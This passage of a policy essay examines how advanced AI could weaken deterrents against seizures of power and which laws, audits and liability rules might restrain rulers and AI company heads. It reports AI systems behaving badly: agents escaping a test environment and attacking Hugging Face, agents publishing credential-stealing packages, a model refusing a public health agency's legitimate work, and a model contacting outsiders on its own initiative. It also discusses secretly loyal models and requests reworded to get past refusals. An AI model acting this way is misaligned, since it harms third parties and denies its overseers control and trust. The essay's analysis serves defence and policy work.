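Advanced AI could reduce this dependence without any drop in trade. Suppose a country's trade with those threatening sanctions is worth 12% of its GDP. If automation doubles its output while that trade stays the same, the share falls to 6%, and losing the trade would do half as much damage relative to the size of the economy. A growing economy would probably trade more, at least at first. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to do the work of skilled employees, so a country with enough computing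 power could produce for itself many services it now buys abroad.

Targets also adapt to sanctions. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about 40% of successful sanctions changed the target's behaviour within the first year, while more than 60% of failed ones lasted over three years. As sanctions continue, workers and investment move into industries that replace imports. A government that expects sanctions can begin adapting before they start by building up stocks, finding new suppliers and borrowing less from abroad. If AI helped targets design substitutes and build factories faster, the period in which sanctions hurt most could become even shorter.

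Other countries might also come to depend on the leading AI state. The United States was the main country threatening or imposing sanctions in 48% of Morgan and colleagues' cases, and Grant and Keohane found it largely immune from sanctions over its own invasion of Iraq. If hospitals, banks and armies elsewhere ran on American AI systems, their governments would have even more to lose from a confrontation. A ruler in Washington might deter them from imposing sanctions by threatening to cut off access.

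Some dependence on other states would probably remain for years. An automated economy still needs energy, minerals, machinery and especially advanced computer chips, whose production relies heavily on Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues compare controlling chips to controlling enriched uranium, though their main concern is keeping chips from terrorists and rogue states. Withholding chips, or the equipment to make them, would constrain a ruler even if it did not persuade them to give up power. It would work best early on, because installed chips would keep running and a large stock might be enough to develop substitutes.

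Hendrycks and colleagues urge the United States to make more advanced chips at home, since a conflict over Taiwan could cut off its supply. Domestic production would make the country more secure, but it would also remove one of the few forms of economic pressure that other states could use against an American president who seized power.

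## How does deterrence change when AI replaces the people a ruler needs?

Even a ruler whom no court will try and no foreign government can pressure needs soldiers, police and officials. Courts can often try these subordinates, so the threat of punishment can restrain the ruler indirectly by making them unwilling to carry out illegal orders. If AI systems did the subordinates' work, the ruler would no longer face this restraint.

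### Why subordinates matter

An American president has broad immunity for official acts, but the people who carry out a president's orders do not. An official who wilfully deprives someone of their constitutional rights commits a federal crime, punishable in extreme cases by death. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat to subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials". Lawsuits for damages are a weaker check, because officials often have immunity or an employer that pays on their behalf.

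South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024 despite the prospect of a life sentence, but fear of prosecution apparently helped keep some of his commanders from enforcing it. A promised pardon reassures subordinates only if they believe the ruler will stay in power long enough to grant it.

### Officials that no court can punish

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) argues that AI systems doing officials' work would not fear prosecution, worry about their reputations after leaving government or have crises of conscience. They could act together at great speed and hide the evidence, which would make it hard to hold them or the people directing them to account. A single AI system might eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy, so it could do far more damage than one wicked official.

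The threat of prison cannot deter software. The rest of the argument is a forecast, because no government has yet handed whole departments to AI.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for systems that are loyal to their principal, the person they work for, but not to the law. They compare these systems to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's hypothetical "bad man," who obeys the law only when the consequences of breaking it would be too severe. An AI henchman would consider only the consequences for its principal, so it would have no reason to obey the law once its principal was safe from punishment. It might even hide its crimes from its principal, who could then honestly deny knowing about them.

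Their example of a prison shows that this could be a problem well short of a coup. To punish a disrespectful prisoner, a warden forges a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, the medical staff believed the note was real, and some states have almost complete immunity from lawsuits. A legislature could close this gap by making whoever installed the system liable, although that person may not have ordered or foreseen what it did.

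AI could also tighten a president's control over officials who keep their jobs. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith discusses this possibility with Alan Rozenshtein, another legal scholar. Career officials currently make most government decisions at a level the White House has no time to supervise. Rozenshtein imagines training an AI system on a president's speeches and past decisions, then requiring officials to clear their decisions with it.

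Goldsmith doubted that such a system could reliably predict what a president would want, especially one whose preferences keep changing. Rozenshtein replied that it would only have to outperform the existing chain of command, and that making a president even 10% more powerful would matter a great deal. Officials could still refuse an order, but the White House would find out sooner and could replace them. Rozenshtein expected AI to be capable of this within three to five years.

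### How many people have to agree

Suppose a plan to seize power needs 20 people, and each has a 10% chance of refusing to help or reporting the plan. If they decide independently and one refusal or report is enough to stop it, the plan has about a 12% chance of going ahead (0.9²⁰). If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only two people, that chance rises to 81%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers.

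| People the plan needs | Each has a 5% chance of refusing | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 1% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 64% |

In the starting case of the earlier deterrence formula, a plotter can expect to gain from an attempt if its chance of success is above 71%. If a single refusal would stop the plan, nothing else could, and each person has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance of success is that high only when the plotter needs three people or fewer. A plotter who needs 20 people should expect to lose about 199 by trying, while one who needs two should expect to gain about 35. Two people would be as great an obstacle as 20 only if each had about a 65% chance of refusing.

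Plotters tend to recruit people who share their loyalties, so if one agrees, the others probably will too. The example leaves this out by assuming that each person decides independently. In the extreme case where all 20 would make the same choice, there is a 90% chance that they all cooperate, and replacing 18 of them with AI does not change that chance. The true effect of needing fewer people therefore probably lies between zero and the 69 percentage points in the example.

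Subordinates also watch each other. As in Apolte's account of desertion, one officer's refusal can make it safer for the next to refuse, so a plan may collapse quickly once it starts to fail. But a single refusal may achieve nothing if another officer is willing to take over. A report to the authorities is more dangerous to the plotters because it can expose all of them at once.

Copies of the same AI system would be even less independent of one another than a group of friends. A thousand robots running the same software would probably respond to an order in the same way. Whether a plan is stopped everywhere or nowhere could therefore depend on whether that one system is well designed and uncompromised.

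### Other ways AI could weaken the threat

AI might also improve a plotter's chances by providing better plans, weapons and hacking tools. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of a system, if each were as efficient as a human brain. That would be far more labour than the world now devotes to military research, hacking and strategy. The forecast depends on AI surpassing top human experts in these fields. If it came true, penalties for failure would deter plotters less, because they would be less likely to fail.

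AI could also make rulers safer after they seize power. They usually face the risk of strikes, protests and betrayal by their allies. Forethought points out that a new ruler could use AI to replace striking workers, and later even the coup's supporters. In the formula, this reduces r, the chance of punishment after success, which matters most to a plotter who is confident of winning.

AI could also let plotters plan faster than courts can respond. Forethought expects that AI could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. When Anthropic sued the US government in March 2026, a judge took 17 days to block the government's measures temporarily and another five months to reach a final ruling. In those first 17 days, on Forethought's estimate, an AI system could do between 17 months' and 17 years' worth of thinking. But plotters would still need time to build weapons or take control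 of existing ones, and institutions can sometimes respond quickly, as when South Korea's parliament rejected martial law within hours.

Prosecutors may also find it harder to prove who was responsible. In an ordinary conspiracy, they can offer one member a lighter sentence for testifying against the leader. They can't make that offer to an AI system, and the leader may be able to delete it or blame a malfunction. If the system were secretly loyal to the leader, the problem would be worse, because investigators might not realise that anyone had given an order. So far, hidden aims of this kind exist only in basic experiments.

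Surveillance could weaken the people who might hold a ruler to account. O'Keefe describes a hypothetical system that would combine data the government already holds or can buy, including camera footage and mortgage applications. It would look for possible crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. A malicious government could use it to search for offences by its opponents while ignoring those by its allies. The charges might all be true, and existing law would make it very hard for defendants to prove that prosecutors had singled them out.

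The most speculative possibility, raised by Hadshar, is a regime that outlives its founder. This would make little difference to the founder's fear of prison, since the founder could not be imprisoned after death. It would matter more to younger subordinates and heirs. A torturer who works for an ageing dictator may worry about who will be in charge in 20 years, and would worry less if the regime seemed likely to last forever.

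### How AI could help investigators

AI could also make some abuses easier to detect and prosecute. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and automatically create records. Other AI systems could search those records for suspicious behaviour. It proposes that governments log all their use of AI, preserve the logs as official records and automatically report suspicious activity to a court or congressional committee.

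The records would be useful only if they were complete and someone outside the ruler's control could read them. Government contracts often require AI companies to keep no data, according to Forethought. A ruler who controls the computers could also turn off the logging, though a sudden gap in the records would be a warning. A system's written reasoning also does not always reveal what led to its behaviour.

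Easier investigation would make punishment more certain, and certainty tends to deter people more than harsher sentences do. A prosecutor with AI could search millions of messages, a task that would once have needed a large team. But this would mainly increase the risk of punishment after a failed attempt, so it would do little to deter plotters who expected to win and then control the prosecutors.

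AI systems might also report crimes or refuse to help with them, and there is already some evidence that they can do both. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial model Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American public health agency. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. Because the agency was doing legitimate work, the incident shows that a model can refuse a government user but doesn't show that it can recognise an abuse of power.

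Anthropic said in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the media or the police in tests where it was exposed to serious wrongdoing and told to take initiative. A plotter could not rely on such a system to keep quiet. But the system might mistakenly report innocent people, and the government could ask its supplier for a version that never reported anyone.

### Law-following AI

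Law-following AI is designed to refuse illegal orders, including those from its owner or commander. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require this in high-stakes uses such as government. Current AI systems can read statutes and court decisions directly, so programmers don't have to translate each law into code, which legal scholars used to assume would be necessary. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future systems to keep up with changes in the law and consult lawyers in difficult cases.

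The aim is an AI system that behaves as though the law is binding, whether or not anyone would be punished for breaking it. It would refuse an illegal order even if the ruler was certain to escape punishment. Immunity might protect a president from prosecution for giving such an order, but it would not by itself make the order legal. This is deterrence by denial, because the ruler would know in advance that the system was unlikely to obey.

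O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the government should not give powerful jobs to AI systems that have not been shown to follow the law. They compare this to US rules that usually prevent people with serious criminal records from joining the armed forces or getting a security clearance. They also consider banning AI from government altogether, but are sceptical because AI could make public services much better.

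The main objection to law-following AI, which O'Keefe accepts, is that the law has gaps that a clever AI system will be good at finding. A law-following system would do anything harmful but legal, such as investigating the president's opponents for real crimes while ignoring crimes by the president's friends. A ruler who controlled the legislature could also change the law, and the system would then follow the new law.

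Reliability is another difficulty. Suppose a system refuses 99% of illegal requests. If someone words the same request in 100 different ways, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, assuming the attempts are independent. A human officer who received 100 versions of an illegal order would notice and might report it, but an AI system might treat each one as new unless something recorded earlier attempts and alerted an outsider.

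### Approval by Congress

The gaps in the law are one reason O'Keefe wants Congress to judge individual systems as well as write general rules. Developers already try to give their models good character, for example, but that would be hard to define in a statute. Congress could more easily decide whether a particular system had it, much as senators question a nominee before confirming them.

Under this plan, Congress would first ban AI systems it had not approved from certain sensitive government work. This work might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the United States. Many agencies would be unaffected. Congress would exempt narrow AI tools, which are unlikely to replace many officials, and would let agencies develop and test systems freely.

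To use a system for one of these purposes, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal, with test results and a description of the safeguards. Congress could negotiate changes and then pass a law allowing only that system. It could limit who used the system, require regular reports or make the approval expire after a few years. Officials who wilfully broke the ban and companies that wilfully helped them would face civil and criminal penalties.

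These penalties would apply to the people who install AI systems, and installation may be the last stage at which a ruler needs human help. Once a system is running, it might carry out thousands of illegal orders without anyone having a chance to refuse. But a president could pardon officials for federal crimes, so the penalties might deter a company more effectively if it also had investors and customers to lose.

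O'Keefe acknowledges that Congress is unpopular, polarised and often unable to pass laws, and that requiring its approval might keep the government from adopting useful technology. To help, O'Keefe proposes an office of AI experts working only for Congress, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. Once the ban passed, gridlock would tend to keep it in place, and a president would need Congress to act before automating the police. But gridlock could also prevent Congress from passing the ban, particularly if a president vetoed it. And a Congress controlled by the president's loyal supporters might approve almost anything.

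### Independent suppliers and audits

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's products would not give anyone control of the whole force. It also suggests that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to carry out a coup. Its later article adds technical limits, such as weapons that work only in certain places or need authorisation from more than one person. American rules on autonomous weapons currently rest on a Department of Defense directive, which the department could withdraw at any time.

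Buying AI systems from several companies makes a takeover harder only if no company's systems are enough on their own. Suppose an army has four suppliers, each with an 80% chance of refusing to help with an abuse. If the ruler needs only one of them to agree, there is a 59% chance that at least one will, compared with 20% if there were a single supplier. If the ruler needs all four, the chance that they all agree is about one in 600. These figures again assume that the suppliers decide independently, but companies competing for the same contracts may well make similar choices.

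Forethought wants auditors to look for hidden loyalties by examining a model, its training data and the code that controlled the training. It also wants several independent groups to try to make the model misbehave. It says security must be strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from tampering with a model or secretly using a version without safeguards. Finally, it wants companies to share their most advanced systems with several outside organisations, so that no small group has exclusive access.

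### Could a powerful leader remove these safeguards?

A president or executive strong enough to attempt a takeover might also be strong enough to remove safeguards against one first. Davidson and colleagues accept this in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, but still think safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. They argue that no one person could remove some of them, such as government oversight or limits a supplier enforces through its technology. Others would be harder to abolish if they worked efficiently and people understood the reasons for them.

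They also suggest that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. If so, safeguards could prevent some attempts from starting, even if a determined leader could eventually get past them. This is plausible for a leader who is otherwise safe and comfortable, but less convincing for one who expects to go to prison after leaving office and so has a strong reason to look for an opportunity.

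Davidson and colleagues think powerful people might agree to strong safeguards now because none of them can be sure who would win a struggle for control. A general might give up a chance of ruling the country in return for protection against everyone else who might try to seize power. That reason weakens as the likely winner becomes clearer, so they want governments and companies to adopt the safeguards before AI could be much help in a coup.

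### Can a supplier refuse?

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has tested whether an AI company can limit how a government uses its products. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for such work and that the law had not kept up with AI's surveillance capabilities.

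On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, meaning that an adversary might use its products to sabotage or spy on military systems. He also warned that the government might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The company refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

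Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company challenged the decisions in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Lin noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official had told the company "we are very close here" on a contract. The ruling struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

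A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found that the department had acted reasonably and had not retaliated against the company for its views. At a hearing in May, two of the judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic could justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

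On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it would leave American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

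A supplier can refuse, but refusing may be very expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A smaller company might not survive such a loss, and a company that saw this happen to Anthropic might not refuse at all. In this case, the threat of punishment fell on the supplier that set limits rather than on the officials who wanted them removed.

The government can also pressure a supplier in other ways. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, according to Lawfare. The department later lifted the controls. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with the government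 on future models and to report malicious activity. The order shows how quickly a government can disrupt an AI company's business, although it was not about Anthropic's limits on military use.

Anthropic's refusal also gave it little control over what the department did with Claude. Its restrictions existed only in a contract, unlike the technically enforced limits that Davidson and colleagues think a leader acting alone could not remove. According to Judge Lin's ruling, the company could not see the department's requests to Claude, enforce its terms through technology, or change or shut down a model after delivering it. Anthropic might never have known if officials had broken the terms.

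The department also had alternatives to Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. In January, he had ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. This resembles the case in which a ruler has four suppliers and needs only one to agree.

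However, the dispute is an imperfect guide to an AI-enabled power grab, because the department was asking for lawful uses, not for help overthrowing a government. Courts and rival companies might support a supplier more strongly if it refused a plainly illegal request. But a leader planning a takeover would probably not tell the supplier, and might present each step as a lawful response to an emergency.

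The government's side also has a serious case. AFPI, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that a company should not have "a private veto over lawful operations", because decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. The appeals court majority worried that overly restricted AI might shut down unexpectedly and make an important military operation fail.

A supplier that could enforce its limits by technical means would have more power to stop an abuse, but also more power over the army, which would be dangerous if the supplier's own head wanted to seize control. Law-following AI might avoid part of this problem if the limits came from public law and were built into a system that independent auditors had examined. The supplier would then not need to monitor the army's use of the system or keep the ability to shut it down.

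## Can legal liability restrain the heads of AI companies?

The head of an AI company has no army or immunity from prosecution. They answer to a board, investors, regulators and courts, and would still do so early in any attempt to take power. Accountability could therefore restrain them before their power became decisive, which is much harder with a president who already commands troops. Ryan (2026), in *When the Guardrails Come Off*, concludes from three decades of work in fragile states that accountability has to be in place before anyone tests it.

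Boards restrain the heads of AI companies less than they appear to. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back and most of the directors were gone. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot remove him. Much of the task of restraining these executives therefore falls to the courts.

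### How often executives pay for corporate disasters

Purdue Pharma sold the painkiller OxyContin, which helped start an opioid epidemic that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. In 2007 an affiliate of Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the drug's risk of addiction. Three current and former executives also pleaded guilty, but only to a misdemeanour, and received probation and fines totalling $34.5 million. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the three knew about the fraud, because American food and drug law lets courts convict executives who were in a position to prevent a violation. The company pleaded guilty to further crimes in 2020, but prosecutors have not charged the Sackler family, which owned it.

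John Kapoor, the founder of another opioid maker, Insys Therapeutics, did go to prison. A jury found in 2019 that he had conspired to bribe doctors to prescribe a fentanyl spray, and a judge sentenced him to five and a half years.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived regulators about the plane's flight-control software. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Dennis Muilenburg lost his job as chief executive but left with about $62 million in pay and benefits, and later paid $1 million to settle civil charges that he had misled investors. When shareholders sued Boeing's directors, insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

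After the 2008 financial crisis, American banks paid well over $100 billion in settlements. Kareem Serageldin, a Credit Suisse executive who hid losses on mortgage bonds, was sentenced to 30 months in prison, and journalists often describe him as the only Wall Street executive jailed over the crisis. Some heads of smaller lenders received much longer sentences. Iceland appointed a special prosecutor, and its courts sentenced the former heads of two of its three largest banks to prison, so the American outcome was not inevitable.

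These cases are famous partly because so few people went to prison. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett looked at 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors settled with a company instead of convicting it. Prosecutors charged individual employees in only about a third of them, and few of those charged were chief executives.

Large companies divide decisions among many people, which makes it hard to prove that anyone at the top intended a crime. Prosecutors have done better against founders who lied to investors. Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos, a blood-testing company, was sentenced to more than 11 years in prison, and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to 25. An AI-enabled power grab by a company head would probably resemble these frauds more than the Boeing crashes, since it would be deliberate and involve few people. Prosecutors might have a fairly strong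 case if investigators found out in time. A president could still pardon the offender, as Donald Trump did in 2025 for Trevor Milton, the convicted founder of the truck maker Nikola.

### Does enforcement deter companies?

*What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, reviewed 58 studies of corporate crime. Most single measures, such as a new law or harsher penalties, had no clear effect on offending. Combinations of measures reduced it, among both companies and the people who worked for them. Regular inspections also looked promising when regulators paired them with advice to the industry.

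This fits Nagin's finding that the certainty of punishment deters ordinary offenders more than its severity. One weakness in the evidence is that regulators who inspect more often find more offences, so enforcement can appear to increase crime even while it deters some of it.

A natural experiment avoids much of this problem, because California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales. The penalties were usually small, so the visits may have worked partly by drawing managers' attention to hazards.

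Someone planning to take over a state has much more to gain than an employer who saves a little money by leaving a saw unguarded, and has already decided to break the law, while the employer may not have thought much about it. Advice would not deter someone planning a takeover, and a modest fine would do little. Inspections would still help, because an inspector who finds evidence of the plan can stop it.

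### Losses too large to pay for

A court cannot take more from an offender than the offender has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. They also have too little reason to buy insurance, since part of each premium would cover losses they would not have to pay if they were uninsured.

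Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion could spend $20 billion to cut the chance of a $20 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. This would save society $200 billion on average. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so it would save only $10 billion on average, less than the precaution costs, and would do better to skip it. These numbers are invented, but the size of the company is realistic. Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026 valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Much of that value would probably vanish after a disaster, leaving even less to compensate the victims.

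Owners can also take money out of a company before anyone sues. As claims over OxyContin mounted, the Sacklers withdrew about $11 billion from Purdue Pharma, roughly three-quarters of its assets. They have since agreed to pay back as much as $7 billion in a settlement that a bankruptcy judge approved in November 2025.

Prison can deter people who have no money left to lose, but its effect is also limited because nobody can serve more than one lifetime. Neither prison nor damages would deter a company head who was sure of gaining decisive power. A disaster might also leave nobody to sue or nobody to bring a suit.

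Shavell's work suggests acting before the harm occurs. A government can require companies to hold more assets or buy insurance, or it can regulate the dangerous activity directly. Regulation can work even if the offender could not pay for the harm, because the regulator can stop the activity first.

### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a huge one, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. One of Weil's examples is an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks or coerces people into taking part. Money can compensate the patients, but a system that does this might have done something far worse. Weil would also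 hold developers strictly liable, meaning that they pay even if they were careful, and require them to carry insurance.

Suppose releasing an AI system carries a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $20 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $200 million. If the release also has a 1% chance of causing a near miss, the developer would bear the full expected loss if it had to pay $20 billion in damages for each near miss. If that chance is 10%, the right figure is $2 billion. A jury would have to estimate both of these small probabilities, and a tenfold mistake in either would make the award ten times too large or too small.

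The US Constitution is another obstacle, because it limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely exceed nine times the actual harm, so a near miss that did $5 million of damage would usually lead to no more than $45 million in punitive damages. The court has allowed exceptions, and in 1993 it upheld an award 526 times the actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But in 2007 it ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and a catastrophe would mostly harm such people.

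Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, objects to relying on the courts because judges and juries would set the rules case by case, years after the events, and developers could not easily predict their decisions. He would instead protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if an approved private body certified their safety practices. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurance would make AI companies safer. They point out that cyber insurers have done little to improve their customers' security.

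A recent near miss shows what such lawsuits might involve. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, reports that about 1,200 AI agents were involved and 700 of them took part in the attack. LawAI thinks prosecutors could arguably apply the main American computer-crime law, but would face hard questions about whether anyone intended the break-in. It wants Congress to extend the law explicitly to developers who recklessly cause such attacks.

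Weil's proposal addresses accidents better than deliberate seizures of power. A model that someone had secretly made loyal to a company's head might harm nobody until the head used it, so until then nobody would have an injury to sue over. If auditors caught the tampering early, there could be no damages even if the near miss was extremely serious.

### What the law required in December 2026

American states have mostly chosen transparency over liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links this partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The table compares the two state laws that followed with the European Union's AI Act. The details come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and, for New York's RAISE Act, from the law firm Davis Polk.

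| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Similar, but report within 72 hours and disclose owners | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
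| AI Act, European Union | Assess and reduce the most serious risks; report serious incidents without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. That was enough to cover California's maximum fine roughly every 40 minutes and New York's every two hours. Any company large enough for the 3% rule to apply would take in the European maximum in about 11 days. A company could face several fines at once, but dozens of $1 million penalties would still be small for a business of OpenAI's size.

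Both American penalties were originally larger. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million. Only the state can seek these penalties, so an injured person has to rely on older laws.

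All three laws fine the developer, which in practice is a company. Unlike the food and drug law applied in Purdue's case, none makes a chief executive personally liable for a violation. Since 2002, American financial law has required the heads of public companies to certify their financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. A similar rule for safety reports would put the heads of AI companies at personal risk of prison.

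The laws also barely address misuse by a company's leaders. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The AI model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A bloodless takeover by an executive who personally directed obedient AI systems would probably fall outside this definition. A model with a secret loyalty might count as evading the developer's control, but only a takeover that caused enough deaths, injuries, or damage would qualify.

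A few provisions of California's SB 53 come closer to restraining the heads of AI companies. The law requires the largest developers to describe how they stop both insiders and outsiders from changing or moving unreleased models without permission. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months. But the company decides how thoroughly to assess those risks, so a head who wanted to hide something could order a narrow assessment. The state might also fine the company for a false statement without learning who was responsible.

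Incident reporting rules have similar gaps. LawAI notes that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law require that physical harm has already happened. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and better methods may soon produce stronger models with less computation. In Europe, it is unclear whether the duty to report covers models that a company uses only internally, which are the kind a company head planning a takeover would use.

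OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to European regulators, but it apparently did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew for weeks before the public did that agents had hijacked a German website.

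### Who would report a chief executive?

If a company's head controls what it tells regulators, the regulators may need an employee to tell them the truth. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than the financial regulator or the auditors did. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can receive a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries.

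SB 53 protects whistleblowers but offers them no reward. A developer may not punish covered employees for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their senior officers every quarter. If an employee accuses one of those officers, the company does not have to show that officer the report. Few other rules in any of the AI laws address the possibility that the wrongdoer is in charge.

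SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without that responsibility who noticed a hidden change to a model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law but may not protect those who report a danger that breaks no law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill. New York's act has no whistleblower protection of its own, but the EU's general whistleblower rules cover breaches of its AI Act.

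Even with legal protection, speaking up can be risky. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and that one of them said the reason was their attention to safety. A dismissed employee might eventually win compensation in a lawsuit, but would already have lost access to the evidence. Regulators can punish retaliation directly. In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, the head of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, though he kept his job.

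If AI does most of the work, fewer employees will know enough to report anything, and the law will have to rely more on inspectors.

### Bills before the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the government inspect advanced AI and block dangerous models. None had become law by 5 December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

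| Bill | Inspection | Limits on release | Liability and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary could block unacceptably dangerous models | Developers liable for unintended actions by their models against others |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model needs approval | A licensing system |
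| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

Of these bills, only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, though just one of its three sponsors is a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, says the bill would also include civil penalties. The bill's liability rule covers what models do unintentionally, so it would not obviously apply to an executive whose AI did exactly what it was told, and that case would fall to ordinary criminal law.

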